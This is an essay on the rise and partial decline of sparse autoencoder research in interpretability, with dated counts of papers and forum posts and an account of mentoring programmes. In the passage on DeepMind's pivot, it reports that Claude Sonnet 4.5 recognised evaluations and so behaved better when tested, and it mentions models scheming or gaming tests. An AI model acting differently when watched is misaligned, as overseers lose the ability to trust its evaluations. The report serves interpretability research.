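# Research Fashion and Herding in Interpretability: The Sparse Autoencoder Boom

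## What a sparse autoencoder is, and what counts as herding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to represent the internal state of a larger one as a combination of a few components, hoping that each component will match a concept a person could name. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network by reverse-engineering its computation. Between 2023 and 2025, much of that branch concentrated on SAEs, and part of it moved away after weak results. Such a concentration can come from good judgement or from herding, which means choosing a research direction because others chose it, beyond what one's own evidence supports. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of the method, because its appeal rested on a specific theory of how networks store information.

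### Neurons, concepts and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each number is roughly the output of one artificial neuron. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers did much of the early work on sparse autoencoders, points out in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like. The recorded numbers are still hard to interpret.

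Working out what each neuron responds to mostly fails in language models, though it sometimes succeeds in image models, where researchers have found neurons that detect curves. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they learn very little about what the model is processing from seeing that it is active.

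The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction shared across many neurons. This is plausible because, although a space with n dimensions has at most n directions at exact right angles to one another, the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that tolerates a little overlap can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. Interference stays low as long as few concepts are active at once, which seems a fair guess about language, since a paragraph about bridges rarely also contains a DNA sequence.

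In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. This showed that superposition can happen, though they thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from many of the field's main groups, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) still left open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or just useful in practice.

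### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, the natural next step is to recover the hidden directions, and an SAE is one way to attempt it. In its standard form, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out in slightly different notation, it consists of two steps and a training objective:

```
encode:   f  = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
decode:   x' = W_d f + b_d
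loss:     (squared distance between x and x') + λ × (sum of the entries of f)
```

Here x is the list of activations. The encoder multiplies it by a table of learned weights, W_e, adds a learned offset, b_e (the "bias"), and applies ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. The result, f, is a much longer list than x, and its entries are called latents. Many papers call them features, but "latent" avoids confusion with the concepts in the network, which are also called features. The decoder then computes an approximation of the original activations from f. Each column of the decoder's weight table, W_d, is a direction, and the set of these directions is the SAE's dictionary.

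The loss has two terms. The squared-error term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the other penalizes total latent activity, which favors descriptions that use few latents. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the squared error. The SAE throws away information if λ is too high, while many latents fire at once and stop being interpretable if it is too low.

An example with two neurons and three concepts shows what the penalty does. The concepts have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (-0.5, 0.87) and (-0.5, -0.87). If the activation is (-1, 1.73), both neurons are active, but neither alone identifies a concept. The first neuron would be -1 for either the second or the third concept at strength 2. An encoder with the three directions as its rows and no bias takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and gets about -1, 2 and -1. ReLU turns these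 into latents of (0, 2, 0), so only the second concept's latent is active. The decoder multiplies the second direction by 2 and recovers (-1, 1.73), up to rounding.

The latents (1, 3, 1) would rebuild the same activation equally well, because the three directions add up to zero, so adding an equal amount of all three changes nothing. The penalty is 2λ for (0, 2, 0) and 5λ for (1, 3, 1), so the SAE favours the first. Its answer is therefore correct only if the network really does use few concepts at a time. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point, with the three directions standing for red, green and blue. A dark red and a medium salmon are represented by exactly the same pair of numbers. If every colour may contain at most two of the three primaries, the pair identifies the colour uniquely, but salmon and white can no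 longer be represented.

The penalty also pushes latent values below their true values, an effect Shu and colleagues call shrinkage. In the example, the loss is lowest when the second latent is 2 - λ/2, slightly below its true value, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the increase in reconstruction error. Researchers have since designed several SAE variants to avoid this.

The bias becomes useful in larger dictionaries. When directions are 120 degrees apart, one active concept pushes the readings for the others below zero, and ReLU removes them. In the pentagon, each direction has two neighbours only 72 degrees away, so a concept active at strength 1 produces false readings of about 0.31 on both. A bias of -0.35 removes these and leaves 0.65 on the correct direction. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a small negative bias like this is enough to identify which concepts are active,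 for suitable sets of directions and when few enough concepts are active together.

The worked example supplies the directions, but a real SAE has to learn them from activations alone. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any given token. An SAE can reduce the penalty in its loss by making its latents tiny and its decoder directions correspondingly long, so the paper multiplied each latent by the length of its direction before applying the penalty.

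An SAE's latents come without labels, so a person, or these days another language model, reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a description of it. One latent in an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments.

### The hope, and the simpler alternative

Researchers were excited by the prospect of a complete, readable list of a model's concepts. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition would, among other things, let researchers watch for a particular concept while the model runs, or turn it down and predict what would change. Their examples gave some reason for optimism. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The most similar neuron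 responded to a mix of non-English languages, so anyone examining neurons one at a time would have missed what this latent picked out. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged picking such cases because they were easy to analyse.

Finding some good latents does not mean an SAE has found a complete list of a model's concepts. For that, every concept would have to be a direction in the model's activations, which is true of some concepts but apparently not all. Concepts would also have to be rarely active, and training would have to find every one of them, which a low loss does not guarantee. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known, and found that three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations while recovering only 7–9% of those features. In a real language model, the true features are unknown. Smith,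 Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described the hope as finding a "canonical set of true concepts" and doubted whether any such set exists.

A linear probe is a much simpler way to look for a concept. It is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. A researcher trains the weights on labelled examples to separate those with the concept from those without it. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an even cruder version, which averages a model's activations on text about cats in many contexts and treats the result as the cat direction. In the two-neuron case, a probe trained to detect the second concept would have weights close to (-0.5, 0.87) and would give (-1, 1.73) a score of about 2, the same as the SAE's latent.

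A probe needs labels and finds only the concept it was trained to find, so it would not reveal the first and third concepts. It can also pick up on something that merely accompanies the concept in the training examples. An SAE needs no labels and might reveal concepts nobody had thought of. Sharkey and colleagues show why this is useful with the example of a small network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic). The network used a Fourier transform, a method researchers recognised only afterwards, so they would not have known to label it beforehand. However, an SAE may lack a latent for the concept one cares about. It also takes far more compute to train than a probe, and typically has more parameters than the layer it is meant to explain.

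When the concept is known beforehand, then, a probe is the natural baseline, the simpler method to which a new one is compared. Without a baseline, a result is hard to interpret. An SAE that helps catch 90% of harmful requests to a chatbot would look less useful if a probe built in an afternoon caught 95%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the team was repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results", then saw the SAE's advantage vanish once they put real effort into the competing method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) accordingly called for rigorous tests of interpretability methods against strong baselines on downstream tasks.

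Smith and colleagues define a downstream task as one that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Detecting harmful requests qualifies, but producing latents with tidy descriptions does not. One can object that this definition favors probes, which suit tasks with a known concept and plenty of labels, while the particular promise of SAEs lies in other tasks. Smith and colleagues answered that a method that will matter for ambitious goals ought to make something new possible today. That seems reasonable to ask of a method with several years of work behind it, but less reasonable for one that is six months old. They also conceded that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

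### Why researchers converge

If forty researchers took up SAEs in the same year, several quite different causes would produce much the same number of papers.

Researchers may converge on SAEs because they share good evidence. Each of them reads the toy-model results, looks through the latents that Bricken and colleagues put online, and decides that the method deserves a year of work. A healthy field should converge this way. But if a single paper persuades forty people, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that paper. Bricken and colleagues mention other researchers who had investigated SAEs independently. That is better support than agreement among readers, but those researchers were also responding to the toy models and so started from the same premise.

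A researcher imitates when she has no time to check a method and takes others' choices as a sign that it works. This is often sensible, because the others may know something. But the next person then counts her choice as another endorsement, although it added no new information. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, each person rationally ignores private evidence and copies earlier choices. Imitation is more likely when quality is hard to measure, as it was with SAEs. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, found nothing satisfactory, and relied partly on reading latents and judging whether they made sense. Shu and colleagues write that more researchers began to follow the approach after Anthropic and OpenAI had applied SAEs to their own large models. That is equally consistent with imitation and with learning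 from a successful result.

A researcher who privately doubts SAEs may still work on them for the sake of reputation, because supervisors, reviewers and employers recognise the topic. If the project fails, the researcher is likely to be blamed less than for the failure of an unusual idea, because many others made the same choice.

Shared tools can also lead researchers to the same method. Training SAEs on a large model is expensive, but once one group releases its trained SAEs, everyone else can start using them the same day. A student with a three-month project and a small budget may pick SAEs over an equally promising idea because the other idea would take two months to set up, without considering what her colleagues think.

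Herding here means imitating others beyond what one's own evidence supports, or choosing a method for the sake of reputation. Acting on good shared evidence is not herding. Choosing a method because its tools are easy to use is a borderline case. A student who does so chooses sensibly, but the tools are easy to use because of what others chose earlier, and the field ends up just as concentrated. In practice these motives mix, often within one person. A method can be sound even if researchers herded toward it, or poor even if careful people each chose it independently.

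Motives are hard to observe, so three more tractable questions are useful throughout this history. Did people choose on independent evidence? If most of them relied on the same few results from the same few groups, we can infer little about the method's merit from their number. How soon did anyone test the method against simple baselines? Concentrating on an unproven idea is much easier to defend if the quick test that could show it doesn't work comes early. Did the boom leave alternatives short of researchers? This is the hardest question to answer, because a boom can also draw in newcomers who would otherwise have worked outside the field, and a crowded topic does the field little harm if the neglected ones would have had few researchers anyway.

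## The boom and the partial retreat, 2022 to 2026, in dates and counts

### Three early reports and their order

The idea of describing data with a few entries from a large learned dictionary goes back at least to the 1990s, and by 2021 Yun and colleagues had applied it to the layers of a language model. The SAE boom grew out of the narrower claim that a very simple version of this idea could undo superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge made the first case for that claim in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a forum post of 13 December 2022 about their work at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up.

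They made artificial activations by adding up a few known directions at a time, drawn from a set with twice as many directions as dimensions. To make the data a little more realistic, they had some directions appear more often than others and some tend to appear together. They then trained an SAE on the data and compared every true direction with the most similar one in the SAE's dictionary. The two matched closely. This surprised them slightly, because an SAE could in principle rebuild the activations well from the wrong directions. The match held for penalties spanning almost a factor of ten, and for dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

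The true directions inside a real model are unknown, so the team also looked for signs of success that don't depend on knowing them. They counted latents that never fire, which become common once the dictionary or the penalty is too large. They also compared dictionaries of different sizes, since two that have both found the true directions should agree. On their own small six-layer language model, the results looked different enough from the artificial case that they called for more experiments. They said they were posting unfinished work so that others could build on it. In an April 2023 update, the two cases looked more alike, but only for a tiny model that represented each token with 16 numbers.

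In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart, Sharkey and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that they had succeeded on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small public language models. To measure whether latents made sense, they used an auto-interpretability score. A language model writes a description of a latent, then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

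"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" scored 150 latents per method for interpretability. On average, SAE latents scored far higher than individual neurons, random directions, and directions found by principal or independent component analysis. The advantage shrank deeper in the network. Independent component analysis did about as well in layer 4, and SAEs improved little on the other methods in the last layer. Many individual scores were modest. The first five latents of one dictionary scored between -0.11 and 0.57, and the best of them responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to people's names.

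Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether latents affect the model's output. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice hands over a snack, the model should name Bob as the recipient. They ran the model on the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied latent values from that run into the original run, a few at a time. They had to copy fewer SAE latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those of the Vanessa run. They concluded from this that a scalable method could resolve superposition in language models, but that claim went further than their results. The larger of the two models had only 410 million parameters, and the comparisons did not include a supervised probe.

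Bricken and colleagues published Anthropic's paper on 4 October 2023. They worked on a one-layer model and studied one dictionary most closely, which had 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron. They had first tried to build models without superposition by training them so that very few neurons were active at once, sometimes only one, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

The paper explains why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and its text contains four equally common patterns, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one pattern, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two of the patterns, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours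 the ambiguous neuron, which gives the lower loss.

Anthropic tested a serious alternative before settling on SAEs, and others could check its reason for dropping that alternative. Bricken and colleagues also explained why they passed over more powerful dictionary learning methods. An SAE can easily be trained on billions of activations, and a stronger method might recover structure that the model itself cannot use. This supports the view that the early convergence on SAEs was based on evidence, at least inside Anthropic.

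Some later accounts get the early work wrong. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga writes that two teams invented SAEs in 2023, Cunningham's at Conjecture and Bricken's at Anthropic. But Conjecture's report dates from 2022, and Cunningham and colleagues gave their affiliations as EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) get the year right but overstate the result. Their table of milestones lists the recovery of true features in a small transformer under 2022. The entry apparently refers to Conjecture's report, which recovered true features only in artificial data.

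There was also contact among the three teams. Conjecture thanked Trenton Bricken for comments on the 2022 report, and he had replicated the report's artificial-data result by June 2023, some months before he appeared as first author of Anthropic's paper. Hoagy Cunningham co-authored Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The teams ran separate experiments, but these contacts and the shared starting point in the toy models are both reasons not to count the three results as fully independent.

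### 2024: SAEs for commercial models

The best dated record of what followed is the *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish work before, or instead of, writing a paper. The page collects the forum's posts about the method. In early 2024 most of them were about small models. On 2 February, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Others extended the method to attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens.

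Then the largest AI companies joined in. In May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which mainly showed that the method still worked on a model people actually use, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic also briefly released Golden Gate Claude. As agarriga recounts, the company turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent so far that the model talked about the bridge constantly. This made it obvious that the latent influenced the model, but it didn't show that an SAE was needed to find such a direction, because the demonstration included no comparison with simpler methods.

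OpenAI followed on 6 June with SAEs for GPT-4. Leo Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty on total latent activity with a fixed number of active latents per token, which avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had posted its own design in April, and on 19 July it announced another, along with early access to SAEs for Gemma 2, Google's family of freely downloadable models. The full release became known as Gemma Scope. Between May and July 2024, three of the best-known AI companies published work on SAEs.

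The three announcements gave outsiders useful evidence that each company could train SAEs on a large model and find latents that made sense, but none rested on an SAE beating a well-built simpler method at a practical task. The DeepMind team later said that during this period it had found nothing broke at scale and had improved its measures of reconstruction error, without knowing what a given error meant for how useful an SAE was.

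Doubts appeared early as well. On 5 March 2024 a LessWrong user reported that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 board features in a model trained on Othello. Later that month another post called SAEs' reconstruction errors "pathological". On 2 August Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind, published "The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong", which questioned the theory behind the SAE effort. By April 2026 it had 235 points from readers' votes, more than any other post under the tag except the one announcing Anthropic's 2023 paper. Anyone who followed the forum during the boom would have come across serious criticism of SAEs.

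### 2025: DeepMind changes course twice

Smith was also the first author of the 26 March 2025 post that many people treat as the end of the boom. In it, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". In their own experiments, simple linear probes had detected harmful requests better than SAEs did, and several outside groups had published weak results for SAEs on other tasks. They wrote that they would not have changed direction because of their probing result alone.

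In the announcement, Smith and colleagues said that they would keep SAEs in their toolkit, that others should continue working on them, and that they might return to the subject themselves if its core problems began to look solvable. agarriga remembers the team as stopping work on SAEs and moving to probes, a broader change than the one announced. The team planned to compare models before and after further training, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. They asked those who continued working on SAEs to spend less time on small gains in accuracy at a given sparsity and more on finding out why SAEs fail.

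Around the same time, at least one of the method's pioneers moved on for a different reason. According to agarriga, Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs because of its theoretical views about how language models store concepts. The group began breaking down a network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what it computes, instead of its activations.

Google DeepMind's team had stepped back from SAEs in March, and at the end of November it gave up the goal they were meant to serve, a complete or nearly complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. It explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one of the posts put out by Nanda, the team's leader. He presented them the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

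The team proposed instead that researchers start from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe. They would then choose a "proxy task" on today's models, one where success would be real evidence of progress on that problem, and first try the methods that take the least effort, such as changing the prompt or reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that can confirm the findings.

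The post's main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's interpretability researchers computed a steering vector, a list of numbers representing this recognition, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate rose to about 8%. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The DeepMind researchers admitted that in 2024 they would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. They acknowledged that one case proves little about SAEs in general, and described it as a clear illustration of lessons from many projects.

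According to the post, the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to find a readable description of any activation. In the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it learned very little about whether this was possible. The researchers blamed their measure of progress, which was how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of latents. They learned far more once they tried SAEs on tasks. They concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for does better to build a dataset for it.

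Some of the team's reasons had nothing to do with SAEs. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as scheming or gaming their tests, and most interpretability methods worked poorly on it. The team accepted that undirected basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and said its own members disagreed about how much of it to keep. It wanted more people to adopt its approach, but did not ask others to stop trying to reverse-engineer networks. The team said it was "pretty hard to tell" whether reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

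### What the counts cover

Publication counts help a little with that question, though it matters who did the counting. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the academic database Web of Science for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The same database had 1,963 publications from 2024 on "explainable artificial intelligence", the much broader field that includes mechanistic interpretability.

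These figures are too small to carry much weight, and they are not entirely consistent. Elsewhere the review gives 24 as the total for a Web of Science search on the same phrase, fewer than the three years add up to. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that such searches miss much of the research because it appears only on blogs and forums, which the database leaves out, and because many people in the field don't call their work by this name. They add that the phrase has meanings in other sciences unrelated to neural networks. LessWrong's list alone has 105 posts about SAEs from 2024, more than four times as many as the database has on all of mechanistic interpretability. The search took place in spring 2025, too early to show any retreat.

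A better count for SAEs comes from October 2026. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey, collected 199 records, merged the duplicates and kept 138 studies. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech.) They sorted the studies by year and by main topic:

| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to October |
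|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing SAE dictionaries | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying latents | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Speech and multimodal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| **All 138 studies** | **1** | **18** | **53** | **66** |

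Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading the bottom row of the table as showing that the field never stopped growing. The table describes the studies they chose, which are mainly publications from 2024 to 2026, most of them from conferences on language and machine learning. It therefore leaves out nearly all work that appeared only as forum posts, and it covers little of the work on SAEs in fields such as biology. The 138 studies also include a few that test alternatives to SAEs.

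The years need the most care, because Lamsiyah and colleagues counted a preprint under the later year if it came out at a conference the year after. OpenAI's SAE paper has been public since June 2024 but falls under 2025, when it appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. *A is for Absorption*, which describes a way latents go wrong, reached LessWrong in September 2024 and the NeurIPS conference proceedings more than a year later, so it also counts towards 2025. Cunningham's paper came out as a preprint in September 2023 but counts towards 2024, when ICLR published it with the authors in a different order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

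The lag between choosing a topic and entering the count is longer still, since a study takes months to produce a preprint. Some of the 53 studies the table places in 2025 therefore began well before DeepMind's announcement in March of that year. The table understates activity in 2024 and overstates it in 2025, and a fall in new projects after March 2025 might hardly be visible before 2026.

Forum posts follow researchers' choices much more closely, since a post can go up within weeks of an experiment. These are the numbers of posts on LessWrong's SAE list, by quarter, up to 24 April 2026:

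| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 2024 | 18 | 24 | 39 | 24 |
| 2025 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 2026 | 7 | 3 (to 24 April) | | |

The list has 177 posts, and the busiest month was July 2024, with 17. The count is a rough measure. Users apply the tag by hand, so the list misses some posts about SAEs and includes a few that have little to do with them, such as one arguing that language models are probably not conscious. A beginner's explainer also counts the same as a year-long project, and DeepMind's first progress report appears twice, once in full and once as a summary.

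### Did output fall after March 2025?

The forum had 105 SAE posts in the twelve months to the end of March 2025 and 31 in the next twelve. More than half of the drop in the monthly rate came before DeepMind's announcement on March 26, 2025. The forum averaged about 13 posts a month from July to October 2024 and 6 from November 2024 to March 2025. The average then fell to between 3 and 4 from April to August 2025, and to about 2 from September 2025 to March 2026.

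This makes it hard to accept agarriga's description of the announcement as the inflection point, at least on the forum. The announcement may well have kept people from coming back, and it gave those already leaving a public reason. Doubts that it later set out in full may already have been spreading in conversation by the autumn of 2024. A post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for?" went up on 1 November, just as the numbers began to drop. Some of the decline may have happened because the 2024 posts included many introductions, replications and small improvements in training, and a field needs only so many of those.

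The number of papers still rose, from 53 in 2025 to 66 in 2026 in the survey's table, even though the 2026 count stops in October and leaves out NeurIPS, which publishes in December. That rise could reflect projects that began before March 2025 and reached a conference late. The survey's bibliography is a better test because it includes preprints not yet published in a journal or at a conference. At least five of them, all on uses of SAEs, first appeared in August or September 2026, about a year and a half after the announcement. It would be surprising if the researchers behind them had all chosen their topic before March 2025.

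The bibliography contains at least nine papers from ICLR 2026 and seven from ACL 2026, the leading NLP conference, with SAEs in their titles. These are minimum figures because they come from one group's reading. A proper count would require searching every conference programme from 2024 to 2026 and reporting SAE papers as a share of all papers, since the conferences have been growing.

The evidence better fits the second possibility, that one group of researchers moved away while others kept arriving. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe how mechanistic interpretability grew up on blogs and forums, apart from the academic NLP researchers who studied language models with their own methods, and how the two communities clashed when they met. The fall on LessWrong was mostly in the forum-based community, while the 2026 papers come largely from conferences where the NLP researchers publish. But the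 counts don't track individuals, so the same researchers may have stopped posting on the forum and kept writing papers.

The kind of work also changed, as one would expect if academic researchers were arriving late. The survey counts 13 more studies in 2026 than in 2025, and speech and multimodal work accounts for 10 of the increase. Without that topic, the totals are 52 for 2025 and 55 for 2026 up to October, which is closer to a plateau than to a boom. The emphasis has shifted from building better SAEs towards using them. Studies mainly about SAE design dropped from 12 to 10, while those about safety and those about circuits and reasoning each rose from 6 to 9.

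The advice to newcomers has changed too. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the researcher knows what to predict, and using an SAE when a reusable vocabulary of latents would help with discovery or with many questions at once. The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion in 2025, although Lamsiyah and colleagues work at a university and had no part in the original push for SAEs.

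Work on SAEs also continued on LessWrong. On 10 March 2026 the user chanind described letting Claude do research on its own to improve SAEs. By late April the post had 100 points, more than all but one of the SAE posts since DeepMind's announcement.

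## How mentors, blog posts and free tools directed researchers to one method

Counts of posts and papers show when researchers rushed to SAEs, but give little evidence of how any one researcher came to work on them. A newcomer might choose a topic with a mentor's guidance, from a published list of open problems, or because free software made it easy to start. The best-documented route is through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that places new researchers with established AI safety mentors for a few months.

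### How MATS filled its places

MATS supported 58 fellows with 17 mentors in the winter of 2022–23. By the summer of 2025 it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and 115 people had applied to mentor. The table shows this growth, along with the share of work on interpretability for the two cohorts around the start of the boom.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Work on interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | |
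| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | about 20% of projects (mechanistic only) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 37% of talks (mechanistic only), 52% (all kinds) |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | |

MATS knew it was large enough to influence the field. After the winter of 2023–24, it estimated that AI safety had about 500 technical researchers, compared with roughly 60 fellows in a single MATS cohort. It warned that supporting too many mentors with the same style of research might "unintentionally steer the composition" of the field. It said it wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that the programme would still contribute something if some research agendas failed.

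For that cohort, MATS's leadership reviewed each prospective mentor, considering how much the person's agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, what the field might learn from exploring it, and how supporting it would affect the wider field. The chosen mentors then picked their own fellows, so the mix of topics depended mostly on which mentors MATS admitted and how many places it gave each. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any. Cohort size depended on donations, which depended partly on donors' enthusiasm for the mentors, so a well-known mentor could bring in money as well as applicants.

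Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, took 10 of the 63 fellows that winter. He first gave 30 candidates a month of remote training, and another 14 people followed along knowing they could not continue. The training included lectures on SAEs, a discussion titled "Is Mech Interp Useful?", and reading groups on four papers, one of which was Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, then a few months old. Candidates finished with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose his fellows mainly on how they did in it. The successful pairs carried their sprint projects into the main programme, so some of them must have chosen a topic within weeks of first hearing a lecture about it.

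Mechanistic interpretability made up about a fifth of projects in one MATS cohort and 37% of talks in the next. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a talk can feature more than one topic, but MATS concluded that the agenda was over-represented. It planned to move places towards research on testing, supervising and containing AI systems.

The procedure had become more elaborate by the winter of 2024–25, when 87 people applied to mentor a total of 223 fellows and MATS had room for about 80. Twelve outside advisers rated the applicants. MATS accepted those with an average of at least 7 out of 10, then chose some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to offset biases it suspected in its own panel. This second step could counter the tendency of average ratings to favour whatever most experts already like. Relatively few interpretability applicants got in,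 but those who did had larger groups, so interpretability's share of the fellows was higher than its share of the mentors.

This policy balanced five broad tracks against one another, including interpretability. A rule like this does little about concentration on one method within a track, where the SAE boom took place. A cohort could look well spread across the tracks while most of its interpretability fellows worked on SAEs.

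### What the fellows published

MATS lists papers by its fellows on a page for each cohort, which allows a rough tally. The count below includes a paper if its title or abstract shows that it is mainly about training, modifying, testing or applying SAEs or transcoders. Transcoders are close relatives of SAEs that use a large dictionary of latents to imitate what one layer of a model does, instead of rebuilding its activations. Counting papers on mechanistic interpretability as a whole takes more judgement.

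| Papers listed by MATS | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | 18 | 19 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 6 | 9 |
| SAEs and transcoders | 1 | 3 |
| Nanda among the authors | 5 | 2 |
| Nanda among the authors, on SAEs or transcoders | 0 | 2 |

MATS lists one SAE paper for the summer of 2023, by Cunningham and colleagues, and it was one of the papers that started the boom. Nanda's five papers from that cohort covered how models represent sentiment, what a single attention component does, how a circuit for German text forms during training, how models compensate for damage to their parts, and one way a popular experimental method can mislead. Anthropic's paper came out between that cohort and the following winter's, for which MATS lists two papers with Nanda as an author. One trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, and the other introduced transcoders.

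Nineteen papers can't represent everything that 63 fellows did, but they suggest that Nanda did not arrive at MATS with a fixed preference for SAEs. He seems to have taken up the method after the results of autumn 2023, and his fellows' work changed with him.

MATS's pages for individual papers and fellows list at least seven more SAE papers from later cohorts. Two of them introduced new designs. Mudide, Engels and colleagues reduced the compute needed for training by sending each set of activations to one of several smaller SAEs. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues nested dictionaries of increasing size inside one another and trained the smaller ones to reconstruct the activations on their own, aiming to keep general latents from splitting into narrow ones as the dictionary grows.

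The other five were about measuring or testing SAEs:

- Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used models trained on board games, since judging an SAE is hard without a list of the concepts it ought to find.
- Karvonen, Rager and colleagues scored SAEs by whether removing some latents could stop a classifier from relying on misleading cues. They used a language model to decide which latents were irrelevant, a job that an earlier version of the test had left to people.
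- Fellows from the summer of 2024 built SAEBench, a set of tests that compares many SAEs at once.
- Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with simpler methods on probing tasks.
- Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in *SynthSAEBench*, generated large artificial datasets with known features, because they thought existing benchmarks on language models too noisy to tell good designs from bad.

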